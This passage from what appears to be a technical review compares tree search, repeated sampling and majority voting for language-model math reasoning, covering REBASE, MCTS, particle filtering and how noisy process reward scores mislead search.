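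| Policy model | Problems | Repeated sampling | MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500, level 5 | 42.7 | 39.0 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500, level 5 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH500, level 5 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.1 |

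Repeated sampling beat ordinary MCTS in five of the six rows. MCTS often kept opening new branches until it ran out of tokens, leaving promising solutions unfinished. Wu and colleagues had blamed unfinished solutions for MCTS's weak results in their own experiments.

The budget-guided version addresses this directly. Let ρ be the share of the budget that remains. The search multiplies the bonus for exploration by ρ, so it explores less as tokens run out. It also adds a bonus for depth to the value of each unfinished prefix:

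$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{\text{depth of the prefix}}{\text{typical depth of an answer}}$$

Suppose the search has used three quarters of its tokens and answers usually appear at step 8. A prefix six steps deep gets a bonus of 0.56, while one two steps deep gets 0.19. The search therefore shifts towards solutions it can finish with its remaining tokens.

With this change, MCTS beat repeated sampling in all six rows, by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The leads are small, at most about four of the 134 level-5 problems in MATH500 and about two problems on AIME. As in other tests, the consistency of the leads is stronger evidence for MCTS than their size.

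With Llama-3.1-8B and 30,000 tokens per AIME problem, repeated sampling produced about 1,039 answers in total, 48 of them correct. Budget-guided MCTS produced 899, of which 414 were correct. Yet accuracy rose only from 5.6% with repeated sampling to 10.6% with the search, probably because most of the extra correct answers were repeated solutions to the few problems the model could already solve.

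The two methods had equal token budgets but still differed in total computation, because the reward model scored each independent solution once but scored the tree after every step. Miyamoto and colleagues leave the reward model's computation to future work. GenPRM's scores were nearly binary in this setting, so they helped rule out bad prefixes but did little to rank the good ones.

A further experiment on physics shows what search might achieve with better scores. Miyamoto and colleagues had no suitable reward model for physics, so they completed each prefix five times and scored it by the share of completions that matched the reference answer. Ordinary MCTS beat repeated sampling by 23.7% to 14.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and by 32.6% to 24.0% with Qwen3-32B. A real system could not compute these scores, because it would not have the reference answer. The lead is also somewhat inflated because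 the final answer came from a majority vote, and a search guided by the reference answer can fill that vote with correct answers.

### Search against a majority vote

*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) directly compares majority voting with on-policy parallel tree search (OPTS), the search component of a method designed mainly for training models. OPTS starts from a complete solution and looks for the point where a new continuation is expected to help most. It finds this point with a value function, a model that estimates the chance of success from any prefix. If the estimate is 0.7 after the third step and 0.2 at the end, OPTS keeps the first three steps and generates a new ending. It does this up to three times per tree, and then each tree contributes one vote.

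The test used a Qwen3-1.7B model and 902 problems from six mathematics benchmarks. At the smallest budget, eight solutions, OPTS scored 66.5% and majority voting 65.5%. At the largest, 128 solutions, they scored 67.9% and 66.9%. OPTS therefore led by one point, or about nine problems, at both budgets.

This test counted each new ending as a full solution, even though OPTS reused the opening steps, so OPTS generated less text than majority voting at the same nominal budget. But the count omitted the value function's computation. The conditions also favored the search unusually well, because Lu and colleagues had trained the policy model and the value function together using OPTS itself. An off-the-shelf PRM would be less closely matched to the policy model's outputs.

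The results can also make the search look far more efficient than it is, because majority voting gained only 1.3 points when the number of solutions rose from eight to 128. OPTS with eight solutions almost matched majority voting with 128, so an advantage of less than 1.3 points at eight solutions looks like a nearly sixteenfold saving. REBASE's sevenfold saving in the original experiments has the same weakness.

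When OPTS could check its solutions against the true answers, it found at least one correct solution to 75.6% of the problems at a budget of eight, compared with 73.0% for independent sampling. At a budget of 128, the figures were 82.6% and 80.8%. Choosing where to restart raised pass@n by only two or three points, even with perfect information about finished solutions.

### Majority voting as the baseline

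Majority voting needs no reward model, so a more complicated method should at least beat it. Many reports instead compare against greedy decoding, which is easier to beat. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that MCTS methods routinely report gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming. A method can make such a gain and still do worse than repeated sampling. In the fixed-budget test with Llama-3.1-8B on the level-5 problems, ordinary MCTS raised accuracy from 22.4% with greedy decoding to 39.0%, but repeated sampling reached 42.7%.

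*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Junlin Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with more elaborate methods on mathematics and science questions. These included best-of-n, repeated revision of one solution, and combining drafts from several models. The policy models ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and some had special training for long reasoning. Majority voting was the strongest method overall. Almost every alternative did worse with two reasoning models, but some occasionally beat majority voting with general-purpose models such as Llama-3.3-70B.

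Junlin Wang and colleagues tested no PRM-guided tree search, so this result does not show that majority voting beats REBASE. They deliberately excluded trained reward models, so the same language model wrote and judged the solutions. Best-of-n is much weaker with such a judge than with a good PRM. In the test by Cinquin and colleagues, best-of-8 with a PRM beat majority voting by 1.3 points, a small but statistically significant difference.

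Another exception comes from models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025), best-of-n and beam search, both guided by a scoring model trained for the purpose, consistently beat majority voting. Beam search matched best-of-n on two sets of arithmetic problems but fell behind on a harder set. The paper suggests that noisy early scores made the search drop good solutions too soon.

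### Combining REBASE with Quiet-STaR

*Inference Scaling vs Reasoning* (Abdelhameed and Halim, 2024) tested REBASE alone and with Quiet-STaR, a method that trains a model to write short hidden thoughts before it predicts the next text. The tests used Mistral-7B and 128 GSM8K questions. The baseline and Quiet-STaR each took a majority vote over six solutions.

| Method | Correct out of 128 | Compute (10¹² FLOPs) | Seconds |
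|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 | 11.2 | 52 |
| REBASE, width 3 | 14 | 2.4 | 8 |
| REBASE, width 6 | 13 | 5.0 | 18 |
| REBASE, width 16 | 16 | 13.6 | 47 |
| Quiet-STaR | 41 | 12.7 | 555 |
| REBASE with Quiet-STaR | 12 | 4.3 | 144 |

The scores of the baseline and the three versions of REBASE differ by at most three questions, well within the noise. Abdelhameed and Halim emphasise that REBASE matched the baseline's accuracy with much less compute. The usual FLOP approximation gives about 130 tokens per baseline solution and about 60 per REBASE solution. The saving probably comes from shorter solutions, since REBASE normally generates about as much text as repeated sampling.

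The policy model was also too weak for a useful test of search, because it rarely produced correct continuations for the search to select. It solved only a tenth of the questions, while Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral-7B solved nearly 90% of GSM8K.

The combination lost almost all of Quiet-STaR's advantage, a drop too large to be noise. Abdelhameed and Halim suggest that the two methods have conflicting aims, since one adds reasoning and the other cuts it back. An implementation problem is at least as likely. They report that the documentation for running Quiet-STaR was incomplete and that some hidden thoughts were unreadable. A PRM trained on ordinary solutions is unlikely to score such text reliably.

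### What tips the comparison

The strength of the policy model affects which tree search is more accurate. In PRM-guided tests by Huang and colleagues, MCTS beat beam search on MATH500 by 63.0% to 59.3% with Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen3-32B, beam search beat MCTS by 86.3% to 84.0% on MATH500 and by 33.3% to 16.0% on AIME 2024. MCTS generated at least about twice as many tokens as beam search in each of these comparisons. The main results include no repeated sampling, so they don't show whether either search was worth the compute it used.

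Evidence on large searches is especially limited because they take so long to run. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) tested beam widths only up to four. At that width, one subject with one random seed took about a week on one A100 graphics processor.

The table below sets out which conditions favour each approach. Entries marked † rest on one study.

| Condition | Favours tree search | Favours repeated sampling |
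|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Hard problems that the policy model can sometimes solve (Snell et al.; Wu and colleagues) | Easy problems, where search gains little or does harm (Snell et al.; Wu and colleagues) |
| Budget | Small budgets (Snell et al.) † | Large budgets (Snell et al.) † |
| PRM quality | Accurate scores for early steps, here computed from true answers (Miyamoto and colleagues) † | Scores that are reliable only near the end (Cinquin and colleagues) † |
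| PRM match | A scoring model trained together with the policy model (Lu and colleagues) † | Problems unlike the PRM's training data (Cinquin and colleagues) † |
| Policy strength | Small or general-purpose models (Liu and colleagues; Xu and colleagues) | Large models or specialists in mathematics (Liu and colleagues; Cinquin and colleagues) |
| Baseline | Greedy decoding (Miyamoto and colleagues; Wei and colleagues) | Majority voting, which cut the lead of search to one point (Lu and colleagues) † |
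| Costs counted | Only the policy model's tokens (Xu and colleagues; Miyamoto and colleagues) | The reward model's compute as well, when the baseline is majority voting (estimate from the figures of Wu and colleagues) † |

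## Why do noisy reward scores mislead a search?

Picking the highest score also favours prefixes whose scores are too high by chance. Best-of-n selects by score once, among finished solutions, while a tree search selects after every step, including the early steps where scores are least reliable. Most tree search designs cannot recover a prefix once they drop it. Proofs show how these errors build up and when an imperfect PRM is still good enough, but they cover greedy, beam and particle search, and REBASE differs from all three.

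### How errors build up over steps

A prefix is good here if the policy model can still reach the correct answer from it. If a search follows one good prefix, and that prefix survives each round of selection with probability 0.95, it survives ten rounds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and twenty rounds with probability of about 0.36.

Keeping several good prefixes makes the search much less likely to lose them all, if the errors in their scores are independent. With three good prefixes, a round eliminates all of them with probability 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. If the survivors' children bring the number back to three after each round, the search has a 99.9% chance of still having a good prefix after ten rounds, compared with 94% if lost prefixes are not replaced.

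Three versions of the same idea give much less protection, because the PRM's scoring errors tend to affect all three together. If half of the 5% risk in each round comes from errors that eliminate all three, the chance that at least one survives ten rounds is about 0.975¹⁰, or 78%.

Yu, Li and Wang looked for such losses in real searches in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They ran a beam search that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step, and completed every candidate 4 or 16 times to see whether it could still reach the correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the search at some step discarded all the candidates that could still reach the correct answer. The scores came from a model trained on final answers to predict success from a prefix, so these percentages may differ for a PRM.

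Yu and colleagues also compared pass@n for PRM-guided beam search and repeated sampling. Beam search led by more than 20 points on GSM8K with one finished solution. With 32, it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH, even though it generated eight candidates for every prefix it kept. Pass@n favors varied solutions, so the gap might be smaller under a vote over the same solutions.

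### More competitors, more lucky scores

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* analyses a simple case. One good prefix competes with n − 1 bad ones, its true quality is higher by Δ, and every score contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The good prefix gets one draw of noise. The bad prefixes get n − 1 draws, and the luckiest of them is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ above average. This bonus reaches Δ when the number of candidates is

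$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The limit is below 3 if Δ equals σ, about 8 if Δ is 2σ, and about 91 if Δ is 3σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

The paper predicts that search lowers accuracy beyond this limit, but that goes further than the model supports. The table shows the exact chance that a bad prefix gets the highest score when Δ is 2σ:

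| Candidates | One good prefix in total | One good prefix in every eight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29% | 29% |
| 32 | 52% | 12% |
| 64 | 62% | 7% |

With one good prefix among 64, the top-scoring prefix is wrong 62% of the time, while a random pick would be wrong 98% of the time. If the share of good prefixes stays the same as the pool grows, the choice becomes more reliable. Independent Gaussian noise therefore can't explain why wider searches sometimes do worse, unless that share falls. Systematic error is a more likely cause because, as with best-of-n, a larger pool is more likely to contain a mistake that the PRM scores too highly.

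In the same paper's experiments, the effect of widening the beam depended on the scorer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions on ten subjects, using beam widths from one to four. When the searches used the policy model's own confidence as the score, widening the beam from one to four changed accuracy by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points. With a PRM, the changes were +3.4, +6.2 and +8.9 points. The paper infers the useful beam widths from these accuracies without measuring Δ or σ, so the results don't test the formula.

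### The theorem of Joo and Klabjan

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, extend the argument to any number of good and bad prefixes and to many steps. They assume that a PRM score is the sum of three parts:

- the true value of the prefix
- a fixed bias, which may differ between prefixes but never exceeds a known bound
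- Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each prefix.

They also assume that the noise and the bound on the bias never increase from one step to the next.

Suppose a greedy search has G good candidates and M bad ones, and keeps only the highest-scored. Let Γ be the largest lead that any good candidate has over any bad one after adding bias but before adding noise. The theorem states that, for any number λ,

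$$P(\text{the search keeps a bad prefix}) \ge \Phi\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{G}\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{M}\right]$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The proof sets a cutoff at a distance λ above the best good candidate's noise-free score. The first factor is the chance that no good candidate has enough noise to pass the cutoff. The second is the chance that at least one bad candidate passes it. If both happen, a bad candidate wins.

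The second factor approaches 1 as M grows, and the first shrinks as G grows, so the risk of failure is greatest when a weak policy model produces many bad candidates and few good ones. With one good candidate, 31 bad ones and Γ = 2σ, the best choice of λ gives a lower bound of 29% on the failure rate. The exact rate, from the table above, is 52%.

For a whole solution, Joo and Klabjan also account for the risk that the policy model generates no good continuation. If each continuation stays good with probability 0.1, all sixteen samples are bad 19% of the time. Drawing more samples lowers this risk but also adds bad continuations that can outscore the good ones. If $\delta_t$ is the resulting minimum chance of failure at step t, the chance of still having a good prefix after T steps is at most the expected value of $\prod_t (1-\delta_t)$. This is the 0.95¹⁰ calculation with a separate risk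 for each step.

According to the paper's abstract, bad prefixes become more likely to receive falsely high scores as reasoning gets longer. The paper's assumptions suggest the opposite, since the noise never increases with depth. Instead, the chance that at least one step has gone wrong increases.

A wider beam helps because the search loses every good candidate only if several bad ones outscore them all. For a beam of width w, the second factor becomes the chance that at least w bad candidates pass the cutoff. In the example with 32 candidates, the search loses its only good prefix 52% of the time if it keeps one candidate, 22% if it keeps four and 10% if it keeps eight.

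The theorem assumes that a bad prefix can never lead to a correct answer. Language models sometimes correct their earlier mistakes, so a real search can recover from some of these failures.

### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan propose a different rule for choosing which m prefixes to keep. Let $s_i$ be the PRM score of prefix i, and let $K_{ij}$ measure the similarity of prefixes i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the PRM's internal representations. Maximin search looks for the set S of m prefixes with the highest value of

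$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j \in S} K_{ij}}$$

Suppose a search can keep two of three prefixes. P scores 0.90 and Q scores 0.88, and their similarity is 0.9. R scores 0.70 and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. With B = 0.5, keeping P and Q is worth 1.78 − 0.97 = 0.81, while keeping P and R is worth 1.60 − 0.74 = 0.86, so the search keeps P and R. With B = 0.1, it would keep P and Q.

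If the PRM makes similar errors on similar prefixes, and B limits the overall size of the error function, the penalty equals the largest possible error in the set's total score. Maximin search therefore maximises the lowest true total consistent with the scores. In practice, B comes from a rule of thumb based on how much the step scores vary within a solution, and this variation does not measure the PRM's actual error.

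The theorem is about independent noise, which variety does not reduce. Maximin search instead protects against errors that similar prefixes share, as in the example of three good prefixes that fail together. DORA also gives less weight to similar prefixes, but its purpose is to stop a popular line of reasoning from taking too much of the budget.

Joo and Klabjan tested two small policy models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, on four benchmarks at budgets of 16 and 64. Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 settings, with ten outright wins and four ties. These are the results for MATH500 at a budget of 64:

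| Policy model | Best-of-n | PRM-guided beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |

With Phi-3.5-mini, maximin search solved 19 more problems than beam search, and at a budget of 16 it solved three more. The paper's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 17% to 35% over beam search. Most of that comes from AIME, where a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% is a relative gain of about 100%. On GSM8K and MATH500 the relative change ranged from −0.2% to 6%. The tests did not include REBASE, DORA or majority voting.

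In a test on 100 problems, Joo and Klabjan added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM scores. Beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while maximin search lost 1.4%. The theory behind the penalty does not predict this robustness, because the added noise was independent. Maximin search probably held up better because the similarity term keeps the search spread out even when the scores carry little information.

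### Premature exploitation in particle filters

A particle filter can also commit early to a few prefixes, even though it selects prefixes at random. If a few prefixes have most of the weight, nearly all the draws go to them, and the other lines of reasoning disappear. Giannone and colleagues call this premature exploitation and attribute it to overconfident PRM scores. They took partial solutions of 1,000 tokens for 128 MATH500 problems and used sampling to estimate how often each led to a correct answer. The PRM scores were consistently higher than these success rates.

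A softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so overconfidence alone does not distort it. Large gaps between early scores concentrate the weight on a few particles, which does harm when later results don't justify those gaps. Giannone and colleagues measured this concentration with the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. It equals N when all N particles have equal weight and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. On AIME 2025, runs with a larger effective sample size tended to be more accurate.

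The weights are a softmax of the scores, so they could not collapse severely if the scores were between 0 and 1. The largest weight would be at most about 2.7 times the smallest, and the effective sample size would never fall below about 79% of N. The collapsing weights must therefore come from scores on a wider scale, such as log-odds.

The correction, entropic annealing, raises the temperature of the softmax when the effective sample size is low. At step t of at most T, the new temperature is

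$$\frac{N}{\text{effective sample size}}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

If eight particles have an effective sample size of 2 a quarter of the way through the search, the temperature is 4 × 0.75 = 3. The method applies the formula only in the first half of the search, and only if the effective sample size is at most half the number of particles, so it never sharpens the weights.

Averaged over budgets from 2 to 32, the correction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 19.8% to 25.1% but lowered it on AIME 2024 from 21.6% to 21.0%. Within the range of budgets tested on AIME, the gain was larger for all eight combinations of policy model and exam when the average gave more weight to large budgets. This contradicts Giannone and colleagues' statement that the advantage is greatest at small budgets.

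A second addition generates and scores one further step for each particle before choosing the survivors. It added 0.6 to 2.2 points with two Qwen3 models but required generating more text. Neither change helps if the PRM consistently gives the wrong line of reasoning a higher score.

Another approach is to correct the scores. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calibrates PRM scores against observed success rates and uses a cautious estimate to decide how many solutions to sample. If the true success rate is 0.2, 11 samples are needed for a 90% chance of at least one correct solution. If the PRM score were 0.5 instead, only four samples would be drawn, and they would include a correct solution only 59% of the time.

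### When an approximate reward model is good enough

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* proves when sequential Monte Carlo (particle filtering) succeeds. It measures the quality of a process reward model (PRM) by its Bellman error, which compares a prefix's score with the average score of its possible next steps. If a prefix scores 0.6 and its next steps average 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the error is 0.2. If a PRM scores finished solutions correctly and has no Bellman error at any step, it gives every prefix its true value.

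Let ε be the largest Bellman error, T the number of steps, L the largest factor by which a score can rise or fall in one step, and δ the permitted distance between the search's output distribution and its target. The theorem guarantees this accuracy if the number of particles is at least

$$\frac{L^6\,T\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}$$

If ε stays fixed while solutions get longer, the number of particles grows exponentially. At ε = 0.1, going from 10 to 20 steps multiplies it by about 600. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the exponential factor stays bounded and the number of particles grows only in proportion to T. Total computation then grows in proportion to T², so doubling the length of a solution multiplies it by about four.

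The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample from the policy model and query the reward model needs computation that grows at least as fast as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$.

These formulas describe how the required number of particles grows, but they are not useful for choosing a budget. With T = 10, L = 2, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee requires about 5,500 particles, far more than the searches in these experiments used. The definition of L also excludes a score of exactly zero, which is the natural reward for a wrong final answer.

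The strict requirement that error be proportional to 1/T is necessary only if errors at successive steps can add up in the same direction. Golowich and colleagues instead compare each score with the prefix's true value, and their bound needs the two to agree only on average. If this mismatch stays bounded and no single step raises the true value by more than a fixed factor, sequential Monte Carlo needs only a number of particles proportional to T². They also prove that it needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ particles in some cases, even with a perfect PRM.

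Meeting such conditions does not guarantee better answers. Sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles beat best-of-n on most MATH500 problems, but process reward models with a larger estimated error often gave higher accuracy.

A search can also limit the build-up by backtracking. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that lags one step behind, so its score doesn't reflect the newest step. Step-by-step sampling gains nothing from these scores, but a method that can return to the parent prefix can use the late score to undo a bad step. The paper's algorithm, VGB, moves at random to a child or back to the parent, with probabilities based on the scores. If every score is within a fixed factor of the true value and the final rewards are exact, VGB gets as close to the target distribution as desired, in time roughly proportional to T³. VGB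 must make its moves one after another, so it gives up the parallel generation that makes REBASE fast.

### Which results carry over to REBASE

| Result | Proved or tested for | REBASE |
|---|---|---|
| Survival chances multiply over steps | Greedy and beam search | The mechanism applies, because dropped prefixes do not return, but no bound exists |
| Bad prefixes win by luck | Greedy and beam search | The greedy theorem applies as the balance temperature approaches zero |
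| Maximin selection | Beam search | Untested |
| Entropic annealing | Particle filtering | The balance temperature could follow the same rule, but nobody has tested it |
| Cost grows as T² if the Bellman error is of order 1/T | Sequential Monte Carlo | Does not apply, because REBASE uses different weights and rounds the widths |
| Backtracking removes the build-up | VGB | Does not apply, because REBASE never returns to a dropped prefix |

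The bound for beam search does not transfer because it depends on a fixed number of survivors. In REBASE, one lucky score can remove many prefixes at once. Suppose N prefixes have equal scores except for one that the PRM overrates by g. With ordinary rounding, each of the others gets a width of zero if

$$e^{g/T_b} > N + 1$$

At a balance temperature of 0.1 and an error of g = 0.3, the left side is about 20. With 16 prefixes, REBASE would keep only the overscored one, while a beam search that kept four would also keep three others. With 32 prefixes, REBASE would keep them all, and with 256 the error would have to exceed 0.55 for it to drop the others. A single outlier is therefore mainly a problem at small budgets.

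Smaller errors also shift the budget. If the PRM's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores of two equally good prefixes typically differ by about 0.14. At a balance temperature of 0.1, the prefix with the higher score gets four times the other's share, or six of eight continuations. In the earlier round with eight prefixes, the weights have an effective sample size of 2.9. A higher temperature would reduce the effect of these errors. The annealing formula would raise the temperature from 0.1 to about 0.2 a quarter of the way through a search.

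The Bellman error can be large even when the PRM's errors do not affect REBASE. For example, if the PRM scores every prefix at the fourth step 0.2 too low, the widths REBASE assigns do not change.

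## Does the method carry over to long-reasoning models and other tasks?

REBASE did well with a long-reasoning model in one small test of 30 problems. Similar searches do better when their scoring model is trained on long reasoning, though most of the gain over majority voting then comes from weighting the votes. Outside mathematics, solutions often have no short answer to vote on, and search has had mixed results in tests on planning and software repair.

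### What changes when solutions are long

Wu and colleagues capped solutions at 1,024 tokens. A model trained to reason at length may write ten times as much before it answers, and it often abandons an approach or corrects itself. In an example from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model counts the letter r in "raspberry" and gets 2. It then continues with "Wait", rereads the word and reaches the correct answer, 3.

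A correct PRM would mark the first count as an error, yet this prefix led to the right answer. In short solutions, whether a prefix is correct so far usually indicates whether it will end correctly, but in long reasoning it may not. A search needs to estimate how likely a prefix is to end correctly, so a PRM that learned to penalise the first mistake may cause it to drop prefixes that the model would have repaired.

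Hariri and colleagues call a check on a prefix sound if it rejects only prefixes from which every completion fails, and pruning is safe only with such a check. If a model can start again at any point, almost any prefix can still lead to a correct answer until the model reaches its length limit. Pruning long reasoning therefore nearly always means discarding prefixes that are judged unlikely to succeed but still could.

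Steps are also harder to define. Splitting at line breaks can produce hundreds of them, and each one is another chance to lose a good prefix. At the earlier survival probability of 0.95 per round, a good prefix has an 81% chance of lasting four rounds but only a 0.6% chance of lasting 100. Memory is another constraint. At half a megabyte per token, the KV cache for one 30,000-token branch takes about 16 GB.

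Long-reasoning models still benefit from parallel samples. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, report that Qwen3-8B solved 68% of AIME 2025 with one solution per problem and 82% with a majority vote over 512. Jian Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, model the diminishing returns as

$$F(N) = F_{\max}\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$$

where p is the chance that one solution is correct and $F_{\max}$ is the highest accuracy the model can reach. With p = 0.3 and $F_{\max}$ = 0.8, each solution after the ninth adds less than one point. The bracket is pass@n for a single problem, so the formula fits a majority vote less well.

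### REBASE on s1

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. The resulting model, s1-32B, solved 50.0% of AIME 2024 problems with one solution per problem. They then ran REBASE with 16 trajectories per problem, guided by the 34-billion-parameter PRM that Wu and colleagues had trained, and took a majority vote over the answers. As the number of thinking tokens grew, accuracy rose faster with REBASE than with majority voting over 16 independent trajectories or with asking the model for longer reasoning.

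The result is encouraging because the PRM was trained on much shorter solutions. But a difference of one or two problems out of 30 could easily be due to chance. The token counts also exclude the PRM's compute, as Muennighoff and colleagues point out. If the PRM processed each token once, 16 REBASE trajectories would need about as much compute as 33 unscored trajectories.

REBASE was compared with a weak method of lengthening reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues told the model to use up to 32, 64, 256 or 512 steps, and at 512 the response exceeded the context window on 12 of the 30 problems. In a separate test on the same exam, step limits reached at most 36.7% accuracy. Budget forcing, which cuts the reasoning off at a limit or appends "Wait" when the model tries to stop, reached 56.7%. REBASE beat the step limits, but that result doesn't show how it compares with budget forcing at equal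 compute.

### Searching over blocks

Kaiwen Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid the problem of defining steps. They trained a value model, which estimates the chance of a correct final answer from any token onwards:

1. For each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, they generated 14 long solutions with four models of different sizes.
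2. They cut each solution at four random points and had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model finish it from there.
3. They labelled each completion as correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit.
4. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict that label at every token of the completion.

This takes 56 completions per problem, no matter how many steps the solutions contain. Math-Shepherd needs eight completions per step, so a single 100-step solution would take 800.

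The search works on blocks of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of 256, it generates 256 blocks in parallel, keeps the better half and generates two continuations of each. At large budgets it also splits the work into separate searches, as DVTS does. It then chooses an answer by a weighted vote over the finished solutions, which worked much better than returning the highest-scored one.

The table shows average accuracy on 120 problems from AIME and HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament), with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy model and a budget of 256. Majority voting scored 39.7%.

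| Scoring model | Weighted vote, no search | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Reward model trained on comparisons of the same data, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

With the value model, the whole method scores 6.0 points higher than majority voting. Weighting the votes adds 3.5 points and search adds 2.5, or three problems. Search helps with every scorer, but it adds only 0.4 points with the two PRMs made for short solutions. One of those PRMs was trained on the Math-Shepherd data, as was the REBASE reward model. This makes a large advantage for REBASE in the s1 test less convincing, although the policy models and search rules differed.

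The same value model also guided larger policy models. With a 7-billion-parameter policy model and a budget of 128, search scored 56.4% and majority voting scored 50.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter model and a budget of 64, search scored 61.0% and majority voting 59.6%, but on AIME 2025 search scored 59.6% and majority voting 67.0%. These comparisons don't include weighted voting, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to search. The value model learned how often a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeds from a given point, which may poorly predict how often a stronger model can recover from mistakes made by then.

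Kaiwen Wang and colleagues estimate that guidance takes far less than 1% of the FLOPs used for generation, because the search uses scores only at the ends of blocks. That estimate looks too low, because the value model still has to process every token in a block. By the usual approximation, guidance would add about 11% to the FLOPs for generation with the 14-billion-parameter policy model. This doesn't affect the comparison between search and weighted voting, since both use the value model.

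### Votes weighted by the model's own confidence

A policy model's token probabilities can provide a score without a second model. Fu and colleagues define the confidence at one position as the average negative log-probability of the k most likely tokens. A high value means that one token is much more likely than the alternatives. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8.

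Averaging confidence over a whole solution can hide a short stretch of low confidence, so the DeepConf method also measures confidence over windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. One version averages the tenth of the windows with the lowest confidence, and another uses only the last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf then takes a vote weighted by these scores, optionally after discarding all but the highest-scoring solutions.

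Fu and colleagues tested three reasoning models on four mathematics contests and a set of graduate-level science questions, with 512 solutions per question. Weighting votes by average confidence, without filtering, never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points compared with majority voting. Small differences in weight can overturn only a close vote. If correct solutions have 10% higher confidence than wrong ones, a correct answer with 40 votes counts as 44 and still loses to a wrong answer with 45.

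Filtering had much larger effects. Keeping the 10% of solutions with the most confident endings raised accuracy in 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other three. The biggest gain, from 69.6% to 83.9%, was for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HMMT 2025. On the same contest, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 88.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. If a model is confident in a wrong answer, a strict filter removes the solutions that would have outvoted it.

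The filter also needs a large pool of solutions. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested it with 128 solutions per question, so the top 10% supplied about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the original experiments. The filter did worse than in those experiments, and weighting votes by confidence again changed the results of majority voting only slightly.

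DeepConf can also save computation by stopping solutions early. It first generates 16 complete solutions to a question, sets a threshold from their least confident windows, and cuts off any later solution whose confidence falls below it. Sampling ends once one answer has a large enough share of the weighted vote. Together, these steps reduced generated tokens by up to 84.7%. Unlike REBASE, DeepConf never copies a promising prefix, so the votes stay separate and each solution can be generated without waiting for the others.

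### When a model judges its own partial work

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) keeps this procedure of pruning without branching but replaces the confidence measure with written judgments. Its method, SCORPIO, has the policy model score partial solutions together in random groups of four, then repeats this with new groups and averages the scores.

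The search pauses every 2,048 tokens, up to four times, and drops the lowest-scored quarter of the unfinished solutions. If none finishes early, 128 solutions shrink to 96, 72, 54 and then 41. The remaining solutions run to the end, and the program returns the finished solution with the highest score.

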